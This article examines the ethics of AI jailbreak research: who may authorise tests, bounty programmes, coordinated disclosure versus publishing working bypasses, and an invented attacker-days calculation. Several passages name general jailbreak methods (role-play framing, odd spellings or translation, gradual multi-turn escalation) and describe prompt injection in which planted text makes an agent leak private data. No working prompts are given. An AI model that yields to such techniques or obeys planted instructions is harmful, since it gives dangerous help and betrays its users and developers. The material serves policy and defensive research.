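# Ethical limits on jailbreak research: authorised testing, the sale of bypasses, and the publication of working attacks

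## What jailbreak research is and where its limits come from

Jailbreak research is the search for ways to make an AI model do what its developer has tried to prevent. Most of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers include security teams at AI companies, government testing bodies, academics, non-profit organisations and a large community of hobbyists. Professional researchers mostly want to find weaknesses early enough for developers to fix them, but a finding detailed enough to help a developer fix a weakness may also help someone exploit it. Company rules, the law and the customs of the security profession therefore restrict how researchers may test a model, what they may publish, and to whom they may give or sell their findings.

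Jailbreaking originally meant removing a manufacturer's restrictions on what the owner of a consumer device could run on it. *Blind Compliance* (2026), a paper that compares AI jailbreaking with coercive control between people, places this older practice in a hacker culture that prized free software and the freedom of end users. Hobbyists who attack language models claim the same values, and the paper counts them among the top producers and distributors of jailbreak prompts. The analogy fails on ownership, because people who jailbroke devices owned them, whereas ChatGPT and Claude run on machines their developers control, under terms those developers set.

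### Safeguards and the ways past them

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers use several at once. They train the model to refuse certain requests, limit who can access it, and search past conversations for patterns of misuse. Many also add safety classifiers, separate AI systems that block requests or answers they classify as dangerous. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that it trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules. Under those rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not help anyone synthesise Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that includes nerve agents.

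A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of using a model that gets past these measures. *Explained*, Kumari's newspaper guide to the subject, describes how users commonly present a forbidden request as role-play, hide its purpose behind odd spellings or translation, or start with innocent questions and move towards the forbidden one over several exchanges.

Jailbreaks vary in what they unblock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a jailbreak minor if it only obtains answers that the classifiers were blocking as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful requests, so an attacker can ask one question after another without starting again. There is no agreed threshold for "universal". In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests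 AI security, applies the word to an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, gives its top mark for breadth only to jailbreaks that work across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. An attack could therefore meet FAR.AI's definition without earning the Forum's top mark.

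### Why developers do not expect to stop every jailbreak

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". The company had an interest in that view, since the US government had just restricted its Claude Fable 5 model over a reported bypass. But outside testers have reached similar results. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found every system it tested vulnerable to some form of bypass. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) covers tests of 15 commercial models from five companies by Cisco, which sells security products. Attacks that ran over several exchanges succeeded about 8% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Against Claude models, only a few per cent of single prompts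 succeeded, but 11% to 16% of attacks did once the attacker could adapt.

Jailbreaks work partly because developers train models to follow instructions in almost any wording, and later training to refuse some instructions cannot cover every wording the models understand. A model may also answer the same prompt differently on different tries, so it may comply with a request it has already refused.

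*Mission Impossible* (2024) expresses this mathematically, treating a model's response to a query about a harmful concept as a probability distribution over possible answers. The distribution is in the "harmful zone" if the chance of a harmful answer exceeds a threshold *p*, and a query that puts it there is a jailbreak. The threshold has to be very small because an attacker who repeats the query needs on average 1/*p* attempts to get one harmful answer, or a hundred attempts if *p* is 1%. The paper then assumes that an attacker can reword the query to shift the distribution towards the harmful zone by up to a distance ε, and derives a theorem headed "Jailbreak is unavoidable". The theorem depends heavily on this assumption about attackers, which is not based on measurement. It also covers only the language model's own output, so it does not rule out a separate classifier catching the answer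 before the user sees it.

Filtering a model's answers for harm requires someone to define the harm first. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) avoids this difficulty by using the deliberately trivial rule that a model must never write the word "purple". With very little effort, the researchers broke every defence they tried that relied on retraining the model or filtering its inputs. An output filter can enforce this rule easily by searching for the word, but no comparable search exists for "useful help with a cyberattack". Any definition of that harm will let some harmful answers through or block some harmless ones.

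Developers trade these two errors against each other. Anthropic's first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. A stricter setting would block more attempts but also turn away more students, programmers and security staff with legitimate questions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company aims to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to monitor use closely enough to shut down those that succeed. Failing to find a universal jailbreak also proves little about whether one exists. FAR.AI found none in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 using basic, publicly known techniques, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak obtained help with cyberattacks from that model. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief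 executive.

### How a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

An ordinary software vulnerability usually sits in a particular piece of code. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a box meant for a name or password, and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate from the command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models have no place for such a barrier, because they do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. The agency was writing about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Much of its reasoning also applies to the related problem of jailbreaking, where defenders have to block a pattern of language and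 there is seldom a single faulty line of code to correct.

Repairing a weak safeguard therefore differs from repairing a conventional software vulnerability. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises two government tests of OpenAI's systems. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, allowed remote control of a session and impersonation of the user, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and found more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI responded with product changes, policy enforcement and further training of classifiers. Even a quick repair to a safeguard tends to make an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out. After the reported bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over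 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

There is disagreement about how hard jailbreaks generally are to fix. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for them because it says fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both views are probably right about some jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows a higher rating for a bypass that exploits a fundamental capability of the model and will take a long time to patch.

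A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, since developers train similar systems to understand the same language. *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Software makers share components too, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) draws on that parallel when it recommends centres that would route reports to every affected party. Jailbreaks do not always transfer, however. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two leading models, but the same attacks produced none in the other two it tested. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the hardest case because developers cannot recall copies that people already have.

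Companies have not settled whether to handle jailbreaks like other flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 18% of the vendors explicitly addressed AI security in their policies, and 36% had no channel for reporting flaws.

### Five levels of detail

A researcher who has found a jailbreak can publish the finding at any of five levels of detail.

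1. That a weakness exists. AISI's announcement that every system it tested had some bypass belongs here, as do FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks per model. Readers learn how far to trust a system, and an attacker learns where to look.
2. Its general class. Cisco named role-play and gradual escalation among the families of attack that worked best. Defenders can direct their testing accordingly, while an attacker still has to devise the attack.
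3. The method. This is an account of how the attack works, full enough for a skilled reader to rebuild it. Such accounts accumulate: FAR.AI assembled its test attacks from more than 60 publicly documented techniques.
4. A working prompt or script. Anyone can run it as it stands, with no understanding of why it succeeds.
5. The harmful output itself, such as the weapon instructions that the model produced.

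Repairing the model's safeguard reduces the danger of the first four levels, but a recipe for a chemical weapon, which belongs to the fifth, stays dangerous even after the model that produced it has been fixed or withdrawn. Researchers need to take care with material at this level even in private reports. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, he included screenshots of the model's answers but redacted the evidence of guidance on a chemical weapon.

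The levels can also be hard to separate. The prompt behind the Fable 5 report was reportedly three words long (Techzine, *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*), and describing the method of such a simple attack reveals the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential and let researchers describe their work "at a high level" after a fix or an agreed delay. That rule is clear about the top and bottom levels, but it doesn't settle whether to publish the method, which is the third level. The case for withholding a method is stronger the more it would help an attacker.

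### Three meanings of "prohibited"

People who call a piece of jailbreak research prohibited may mean any of three things.

A contract may bar jailbreak research. An AI company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, and its terms of service make that list binding. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies can enforce the terms by closing accounts or taking legal action. A researcher who asks a chatbot to write ransomware only to see whether it will refuse can still break the policy.

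The law may bar some jailbreak research. In many countries it is a crime to make or keep a sexual image of a child, and a tester who gets an image generator to produce one cannot assume that a research purpose will be a defence.

The security profession may also condemn jailbreak research that breaks no law. If a researcher posts a powerful working prompt on social media before telling the developer, the post may be legal, but many security professionals would regard it as irresponsible because others can use the prompt before a fix exists. The Frontier Model Forum applies a similar norm to its own work. Its *AI-Cyber Workstream* says that experts review its cyber publications for hazardous information before release. Outside such bodies, the norms are much less definite. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers' impressions varied widely on whether to warn companies before publication,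 and on whether to release findings, methods or prompts at all.

The three often conflict. For example, much independent safety research has breached a contract but had the profession's approval.

### Who can give permission

Permission to test a system comes from its owner. Anthropic says of security work in general that the same break-in is legitimate or harmful depending on who does it and under what authorisation. An owner can authorise tests only of what it owns. The NCSC, for instance, invites reports about its own web domain under its disclosure policy, which does not authorise anyone to test another organisation's site. A company that builds a product on another company's model can authorise tests of its own product, but it cannot waive the model developer's terms. An owner's consent also cannot make a criminal image lawful.

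A tester's employer cannot authorise an attack on someone else's system, even if it pays for the work and approves it internally. Acting in the public interest does not give a tester authorisation either, though a prosecutor may take it into account. The US Department of Justice stated in 2022 that good-faith security research should not lead to charges, but that policy does not oblige an AI company to leave a researcher's account open. Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, a commitment by companies not to punish good-faith research within set conditions, because researchers acting in the public interest lacked that protection.

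A model cannot consent to a test on its owner's behalf, even if it replies, when asked, that the test is authorised. A jailbreak gets a model to write things its owner does not want written, and it can get the model to write that the test is authorised as easily as anything else.

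## Arguments for and against publishing a working bypass

A researcher who finds a working bypass, a ready-to-run prompt or script, has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. Supporters of delay argue that the developer should hear first and have time to repair the safeguard before anyone publishes. Supporters of permanent withholding argue that some working attacks should stay private even after the repair, because the harm they lead to is too severe. Researchers who find software flaws usually warn the vendor, wait and then publish. That practice supports delay but not permanent withholding, which needs a separate defence.

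### The software debate

In his computer security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (2000) called the period in which attackers can exploit a flaw the "window of exposure". The window stays open until the vendor issues a patch and users install it. Its size depends on how many people can exploit the flaw and for how long. The number of people rises when someone announces the flaw, and rises much faster when someone publishes an automatic tool for exploiting it. A working bypass is already such a tool, since using it may only require pasting text into a chat window.

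Advocates of secrecy want to limit the number of attackers. Crypto-Gram (2001) reported that Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the routine publication of flaws "information anarchy" and accused researchers of arming hackers. Advocates of full disclosure want to shorten the time during which attackers can exploit a flaw, so they publish everything immediately to make the vendor hurry. Schneier thought that both approaches worked better in theory than in practice. If one researcher keeps a flaw secret, another can still find and publish it, and some vendors ignore even well-known flaws. Even a prompt patch doesn't protect people who don't install it. In early 2000 thieves stole credit card details through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that had had a patch for a year and a half. According to eWeek's *When to Shed Light*, opponents of full disclosure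 made the same point about the Slammer worm, which spread through a flaw in a Microsoft database product.

Coordinated disclosure was the compromise. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center in the United States has taken reports of flaws, arranged fixes with the affected vendors and then published advisories. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the traditional embargo as a few months long, and researchers could still privately warn other affected parties during that time. A vendor that knew when the embargo would end had a reason to finish the patch by then.

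### Telling the developer first

Only the developer can change the safeguards on a model that it hosts, but anyone with an account can use a bypass. If the developer and an attacker learn of a bypass on the same day, the attacker can use it immediately, while the developer still has to design and test a fix.

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), the main ethical framework for computing research, also raises this concern with timing. It sets out four principles, three of them adapted from the 1979 Belmont Report on medical and behavioural research. Respect for persons covers people who are not subjects of a study but are affected by it, which would include a model's ordinary users and the possible victims of its misuse. Beneficence requires researchers to weigh probable harms against probable benefits and to consider how criminals might use the published results.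 Justice concerns who carries the burdens, and here the report warns that attackers may exploit a published flaw faster than others can repair it, so publication may help attackers most in the short term. Respect for law and public interest requires researchers to be open about their methods and results, though the form this takes depends on how the harms and benefits compare.

The framework therefore supports delaying publication while the developer works on a repair, but its demand for openness counts against withholding the attack indefinitely. It sets no time limit. In a companion guide, *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally (2013) ask researchers how the number of systems that attackers have exploited compares over time with the number that defenders have repaired. The best time to publish depends on this comparison,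 but researchers seldom have the data to track either number for a jailbreak.

Telling the developer first also works only if the developer listens. The UK's NCSC and AISI have backed bug bounties for safeguard bypasses, arguing that disclosure already makes ordinary software more secure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But many vendors offer no official way to report a jailbreak, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, and those with an address for reports may not answer. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI his universal jailbreak, he received only an automated reply.

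### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, questioned whether AI researchers should borrow the customs of software security. They began with a 2019 dispute over GPT-2, a text generator. OpenAI had held back the full version for fear of mass-produced fake news, and called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics also argued from software security. One of two Brown University students who had rebuilt the model objected that software embargoes often last about a month, while OpenAI's delay lasted several. Shevlane and Dafoe thought such comparisons assumed too much similarity between the two fields.

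Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have had it anyway. It matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. A working bypass, like ready-made exploit code, widens this zone to include people with hardly any skill. A description of the general class of attack helps far fewer of these people. There is some evidence that dangerous people would use working bypasses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and explosives.

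Publication helps defenders if they did not already know of the weakness and a good repair exists that can reach everyone cheaply. Software is usually easy to repair. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that closes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Mechanical locks are harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary tenant's key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge helps defenders even less, because it does not help anyone build a shelter.

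Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that somebody else would soon have published the same thing, and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to take. The advice suits jailbreaks because separate publications add up, as they did for FAR.AI's test attacks. Researchers can still legitimately ask whether attackers would have found the bypass themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication reduces security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and does so more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that some AI misuse exploits social habits that can't be patched, such as trusting a familiar voice, which criminals exploited by imitating a chief executive over the telephone. This applies only partly to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak exploits a system that one company controls and can change centrally. A fix reaches every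 user of a hosted model at once, which software vendors in 2000 could not manage, but it is often incomplete. The factors Shevlane and Dafoe consider are therefore more useful here than their conclusion. They also count only effects on security, so publication that reduces security could still be worthwhile for its scientific benefits.

### A worked example

Publishing a working bypass can lead to a faster fix, but it also lets more people use the attack. Suppose five people know an attack, and the developer would take 30 days to fix it after a private report. If the researcher publishes it instead, 200 more people learn it, but public pressure cuts the time to 20 days. If one attacker-day is one person able to use the attack for one day, private reporting results in 150 attacker-days and publication in 4,100.

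| People who already know (invented) | Attacker-days, private report | Attacker-days, publication |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 × 30 = 150 | 205 × 20 = 4,100 |
| 400 | 400 × 30 = 12,000 | 600 × 20 = 12,000 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 × 30 = 60,000 | 2,200 × 20 = 44,000 |

Suppose publishing a bypass shortens the period of exposure from 30 days to 20 but adds 200 people to those who know it. The two choices can be compared by multiplying the number of people who know by the days of exposure. If five people already know, the total is 4,100 with publication and 150 without, so publication is about 27 times worse. If 2,000 already know, publication gives the lower total, 44,000 compared with 60,000. For *n* people who already know, publication gives the lower total when 20(*n* + 200) is less than 30*n*, which is when *n* is above 400.

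The number of people who already know the bypass can therefore change whether publishing it is better, but only because publicity speeds up the fix. If the developer would take 30 days either way, publishing adds attackers and saves no time, however many people already knew. If only five people know, publishing is better only if publicity produces a fix in under 18 hours or a private fix would take more than 820 days.

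Nobody can count the people who secretly hold an attack, but the time and money testers need to find it give a rough indication of the number. People's guesses about that number can weaken their own case. Pete Lindstrom, a security analyst who opposed full disclosure, told eWeek that people should assume others were finding flaws and keeping quiet about them. In the example, that assumption strengthens the case for publication.

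### Partial fixes, shared weaknesses and open weights

The example also assumes that the fix ends the danger, although many repairs to safeguards only reduce it. Suppose 2,000 people knew of the attack at the start and the fix leaves it a tenth as useful, so each attacker-day after the fix counts as a tenth of one before it. Over a year, private reporting then gives 127,000 attacker-days and publication 119,900, so the advantage of publication shrinks from 16,000 to 7,100. If more than about 18% of the attack's usefulness survives the fix, private reporting gives fewer attacker-days than publication. Some repairs leave much less than that, including the one Anthropic made after the Fable 5 report.

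If no fix is possible, publication leaves 200 more people able to use the attack for as long as the model remains in use. That adds 73,000 attacker-days in a year, whether five people or 2,000 already knew. If a fix is possible but the company ignores private reports, silence can eventually lead to more attacker-days than publication. If five people know the attack, silence adds five attacker-days every day, and after 820 days the total exceeds that of publication followed by a fix on day 20. A researcher deciding whether to publish an unfixed flaw therefore needs to know whether the developer is unable or unwilling to fix it.

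Telling only one developer about a bypass is a poor idea if it also works on other developers' models. Suppose that five people know an attack that works on four companies' models, and that we measure exposure over a year in attacker-days, the number of people who know the attack multiplied by the days each model remains vulnerable. If only one company is told and it fixes its model in 30 days, the other three stay exposed and the total is 5,625. If publication raises the number of attackers to 205 and all four companies fix their models in 20 days, the total is 16,400. If all four are told privately and each takes 30 days, it is 600. Sharing a finding widely among developers is therefore far better than publishing it or telling only one of them, but the confidentiality agreements of bounty programmes can hinder this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether testers bound by these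 agreements may warn a second company. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members to share such information, but companies outside the Forum do not benefit.

Open-weight models are the closest to having no fix, since a corrected version does not replace existing copies. But anyone with the skill to retrain a copy can remove its refusals without a jailbreak, so a published prompt mainly helps people who cannot train a model. How much harm they could do depends on the model. *Policy Pulse* reported that US government testers judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, to be about eight months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability. A researcher might reasonably publish a bypass for a weak open model after checking that the same prompt does not work on a stronger one.

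### Withholding the working attack permanently

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gives the general reason someone might withhold a true finding, which is that spreading it may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom calls this risk an information hazard. Detailed information such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard. A general idea can be an idea hazard even without the details, if a capable reader can work them out. Drawing attention to an especially effective method can be an attention hazard even when the method is already public, because it saves an attacker the search.

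A working bypass for severe harms is a data hazard in Bostrom's terms. Withholding it removes only part of the risk, since attackers can still learn where to start from an announcement that one familiar type of attack defeats every model's biological safeguards. Bostrom also warns that clumsy secrecy can attract interest, as when the British government tried to ban the memoir *Spycatcher* and made it a bestseller. He catalogues possible harms and expressly does not weigh them against the benefits of information, so his paper gives a researcher reasons to stop and think but cannot settle whether to publish a particular prompt.

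Anyone arguing for permanently withholding a prompt has to compare what it adds with what readers can learn without it. A paper can omit the prompt and still report that a weakness exists, what general type of attack exposed it, how often the attack worked and how the developer responded. The exact prompt also lets readers reproduce the result and test their own defences, but other developers, government testers and reviewers can do this with a private copy. Attackers can use even an old prompt on unrepaired models or as a starting point for a new one. If the prompt produces insults or tasteless jokes, the scientific value of publishing it easily outweighs that risk. If it produces help with a biological weapon, sharing it privately preserves much of the value while giving attackers far less to use.

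Shevlane and Dafoe point out that greater potential harm magnifies both the good and the bad effects of disclosure, so if publication would reduce misuse, it becomes more valuable as the stakes rise. Severity alone is therefore not a reason for secrecy. However, researchers seldom know whether publication would reduce misuse or increase it.

Suppose, in the invented example, that either five or 2,000 people know the attack, with equal probability. The average is 30,075 attacker-days for private reporting and 24,050 for publication, which favours publication. This average is a suitable measure for harms that accumulate, such as fraudulent emails, but less suitable for a single catastrophe. If each attacker-day carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chances of one occurring before the fix are as follows.

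| People who already know (invented) | Private report | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5% | 34% |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Even chance of either | 51% | 66% |

Private reporting now does better. If 2,000 people have the attack, catastrophe is almost certain with either approach, so publication prevents little, but if only five have it, keeping it secret greatly reduces the risk. The result depends on the daily risk. At one in a million, publication is slightly better again, with a 2.4% chance of catastrophe compared with 2.9% for private reporting.

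Publication cannot be reversed, and this is a firmer reason for caution because it does not depend on a guess about daily risk. A researcher who withholds a prompt can release it later if thousands of people turn out to have it. Once others have copied a prompt, nobody can recall it or undo deaths it helped to cause. This is a reason to wait for better information, so it justifies withholding the prompt only while severe harm remains possible and wider publication would add to the danger.

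### The case for open publication, and the replies

Publishing a working prompt lets anyone check a company's claims about its model's security, while secrecy protects the company from criticism. Anthropic's bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's equivalent restriction covers all prompts, outputs and findings. The companies also grade the severity of reports by criteria that participants cannot see, while advertising how well their models withstand testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that these confidentiality agreements do more for company reputations than for public safety.

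However, critics can usually make their case by reporting only that the weakness exists, how often the attack succeeds, the dates and the company's response. An independent body could confirm the claim by running the prompt, without publishing it. This answers the demand to publish prompts, but it does not justify agreements that forbid even a summary after the weakness is fixed.

Secrecy also lets a company delay its response. A developer that has made no commitments can leave a report unanswered, and it may have a legal motive to do so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a model's risks could later help people sue its developer for negligence. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, finds that companies set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act.

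A deadline answers part of this objection. The researcher can tell the developer from the start that a general account of the bypass will appear on a fixed date, and can warn governments and other affected companies in the meantime. But a general account puts less pressure on a company than a prompt that journalists can try themselves. If the company has ignored repeated reports and the possible harm is modest, publishing the prompt may be the only effective pressure left, and the tradition in software security supports doing so. When the possible harm is severe, however, publishing the prompt gives new attackers a working method before anyone has agreed to fix the flaw.

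Secrecy also harms defenders. Academics who design safeguards need realistic attacks to test them against, and businesses that build products on a model need to know how it fails. Schneier accepted that full disclosure causes damage, but thought everyone would be much worse off if only a privileged few knew about vulnerabilities. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, defended the immediate release of his team's text generator on similar grounds, arguing that researchers need access to a dangerous tool to guard against it.

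Controlled sharing can serve many of these people, and a description of the type of attack may be enough to guide a company's own tests. Shevlane and Dafoe add that the defenders are sometimes large technology companies, which are the most likely to find a weakness on their own. This weakens the case for publication where only a large developer can make the repair, but it doesn't help a small company or university group that was left out of the controlled sharing.

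Private channels favour insiders in other ways. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have needed personal contacts at AI companies to get findings noticed, and most researchers have none. AISI, by contrast, tested OpenAI's systems using versions that did not refuse requests and had access to the safety monitor's reasoning. According to Burges Salmon, this access helped testers find more sophisticated weaknesses and sped up repairs. Some outsiders refuse to sign confidentiality agreements and post their jailbreaks on X instead, so a closed system can lead to the publication it was meant to prevent.

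Opponents of publication reply that developers should make it easier to report bypasses while the prompts stay private. Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 accepts reports from anyone, requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers tell other affected companies, though it pays nothing. In July 2026 researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's process. Developers can still decline to take part in that process, and many outsiders who find a dangerous bypass have no reliable way to report it privately.

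## What testing programmes authorise and where their permission stops

Anyone who reports a bypass to an AI company also reveals that they have been attacking its model. A few researchers have permission for such attacks through a bounty programme or a contract. The rest use ordinary accounts, and the terms they accepted may forbid the tests they ran.

### The terms of an ordinary account

Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies' terms of service, and how they enforce them, discourage good-faith safety research as well as misuse. A researcher who loses an account can no longer repeat a test or check whether a fix worked. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers had lost accounts at many companies, and that less established people also worried about their chances of being hired there. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024),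 in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, accused companies of implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. They pointed out that the US Congress had encouraged companies to protect security researchers but had done nothing similar for AI safety research.

This evidence shows that researchers were worried and that some lost access, but not how much research the terms prevented, because projects that researchers quietly drop leave no record. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) still lists lost access and legal threats among the risks of probing models, but cites the 2024 paper for this and gives no newer count.

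Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted disclosure practice. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. The signatures show that many people in the field shared the concern, but not how often companies had punished researchers.

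Companies have a practical reason for forbidding these tests in general terms. A researcher and a criminal may type the same prompt, and either can claim to be doing research. Anthropic has this difficulty with its own customers, and it expects Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and bug bounty work until it has better ways to limit such help to people it knows to be legitimate. Security professionals are therefore refused even when they have a client's written permission.

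The 2024 proposal suggested that universities and other trusted organisations could vet researchers in advance, and that companies could give reasons for suspensions and hear appeals. Institutional vetting would do little for hobbyists, who find many jailbreaks but often don't belong to an institution. They could appeal, but only after the company had suspended them. Most companies that permit jailbreak research have preferred to choose the testers themselves.

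### Programmes that invite jailbreaks and programmes that exclude them

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for risks that do not count as ordinary security vulnerabilities. Much of it concerns agents, AI systems that browse the web or take other actions for a user. A researcher can report, for instance, that an attacker's planted text reliably takes over someone's agent and makes it leak private information. OpenAI also accepts reports of leaks of its proprietary information and of ways to evade its account controls, including suspensions and bans.

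OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this programme. Its examples are minor (a model using rude language or returning information that a search engine would easily find), but the exclusion covers more than these. OpenAI may reward a flaw outside its list if the flaw opens a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition is hard to meet for a behavioural flaw, such as a tendency to give bad advice to suicidal users, because even when the flaw is serious, the researcher may have no single technical fix to suggest.

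OpenAI runs separate programmes for biological risks, which researchers must apply to join. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten biology and chemistry safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The first person to find one would earn $25,000, and the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts would earn $10,000. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the scheme permanent and private, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000.

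Anthropic makes a similar division. Under rules updated on 7 May 2026, its public bug bounty covers infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays accepted applicants for universal jailbreaks that draw out detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. It offers up to $35,000, compared with the $15,000 maximum offered to invited testers in 2024. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, however, is open to anyone.

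The table compares these programmes with the AI safe harbour of HackerOne, which hosts bounty programmes for other organisations. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* describes what organisations promise when they adopt the safe harbour.

| Programme | What it covers | Accounts | Confidentiality | Payment | Protection promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Agent misuse, proprietary information, account controls; excludes jailbreaks | No rule in the announcement | No rule in the announcement | Rewards, with no amounts in the announcement | None in the announcement |
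| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set challenge | Applicant's existing ChatGPT account | Non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak; possible smaller awards | None in the invitation |
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks that answer a set of questions | Account under a HackerOne address, with free model access | Non-disclosure agreement, covering even fixed jailbreaks | Up to $35,000 | None on the programme's page |
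| Anthropic, cyber | Possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No rule in the announcement | No agreement required | None | None in the announcement |
| Anthropic, public bug bounty | Infrastructure and code; excludes jailbreaks | Tester's own, under a HackerOne address | No disclosure before Anthropic's written confirmation | Varies; $100 for some minor findings | No legal action, if Anthropic judges the work to be in good faith |
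| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | AI systems the adopting organisation owns or controls | Set by each programme | Set by each programme | Set by each programme | No legal action, limited exemption from terms, support against third parties' claims |

The biology programmes offer the most money and impose the strictest secrecy. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by an internal rubric, and a tester who disagrees with a grade cannot show the jailbreak to outsiders for a second opinion.

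### What a safe harbour promises

In the safe harbour for its public bug bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy, but the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, likewise excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". In both documents, the company says it welcomes jailbreak reports and gives an email address for them. A researcher who accepts Anthropic's invitation to send a jailbreak with enough detail to replicate it is therefore not clearly covered by the promise not to sue.

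Even for software flaws, the promise covers legal action but doesn't mention account suspensions. Anthropic says it will generally presume that a researcher acted in good faith if they followed a list of conditions. This gives an honest tester some assurance, but Anthropic reserves the final decision.

HackerOne introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026 to cover tests that older promises to security researchers did not clearly protect. HackerOne says it applies to probing a model's behaviour, including attempts to get past safeguards. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The organisation also gives researchers limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports them if a third party brings a claim over the authorised work. These commitments are closer to what Longpre and colleagues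 wanted than a promise not to sue would be on its own.

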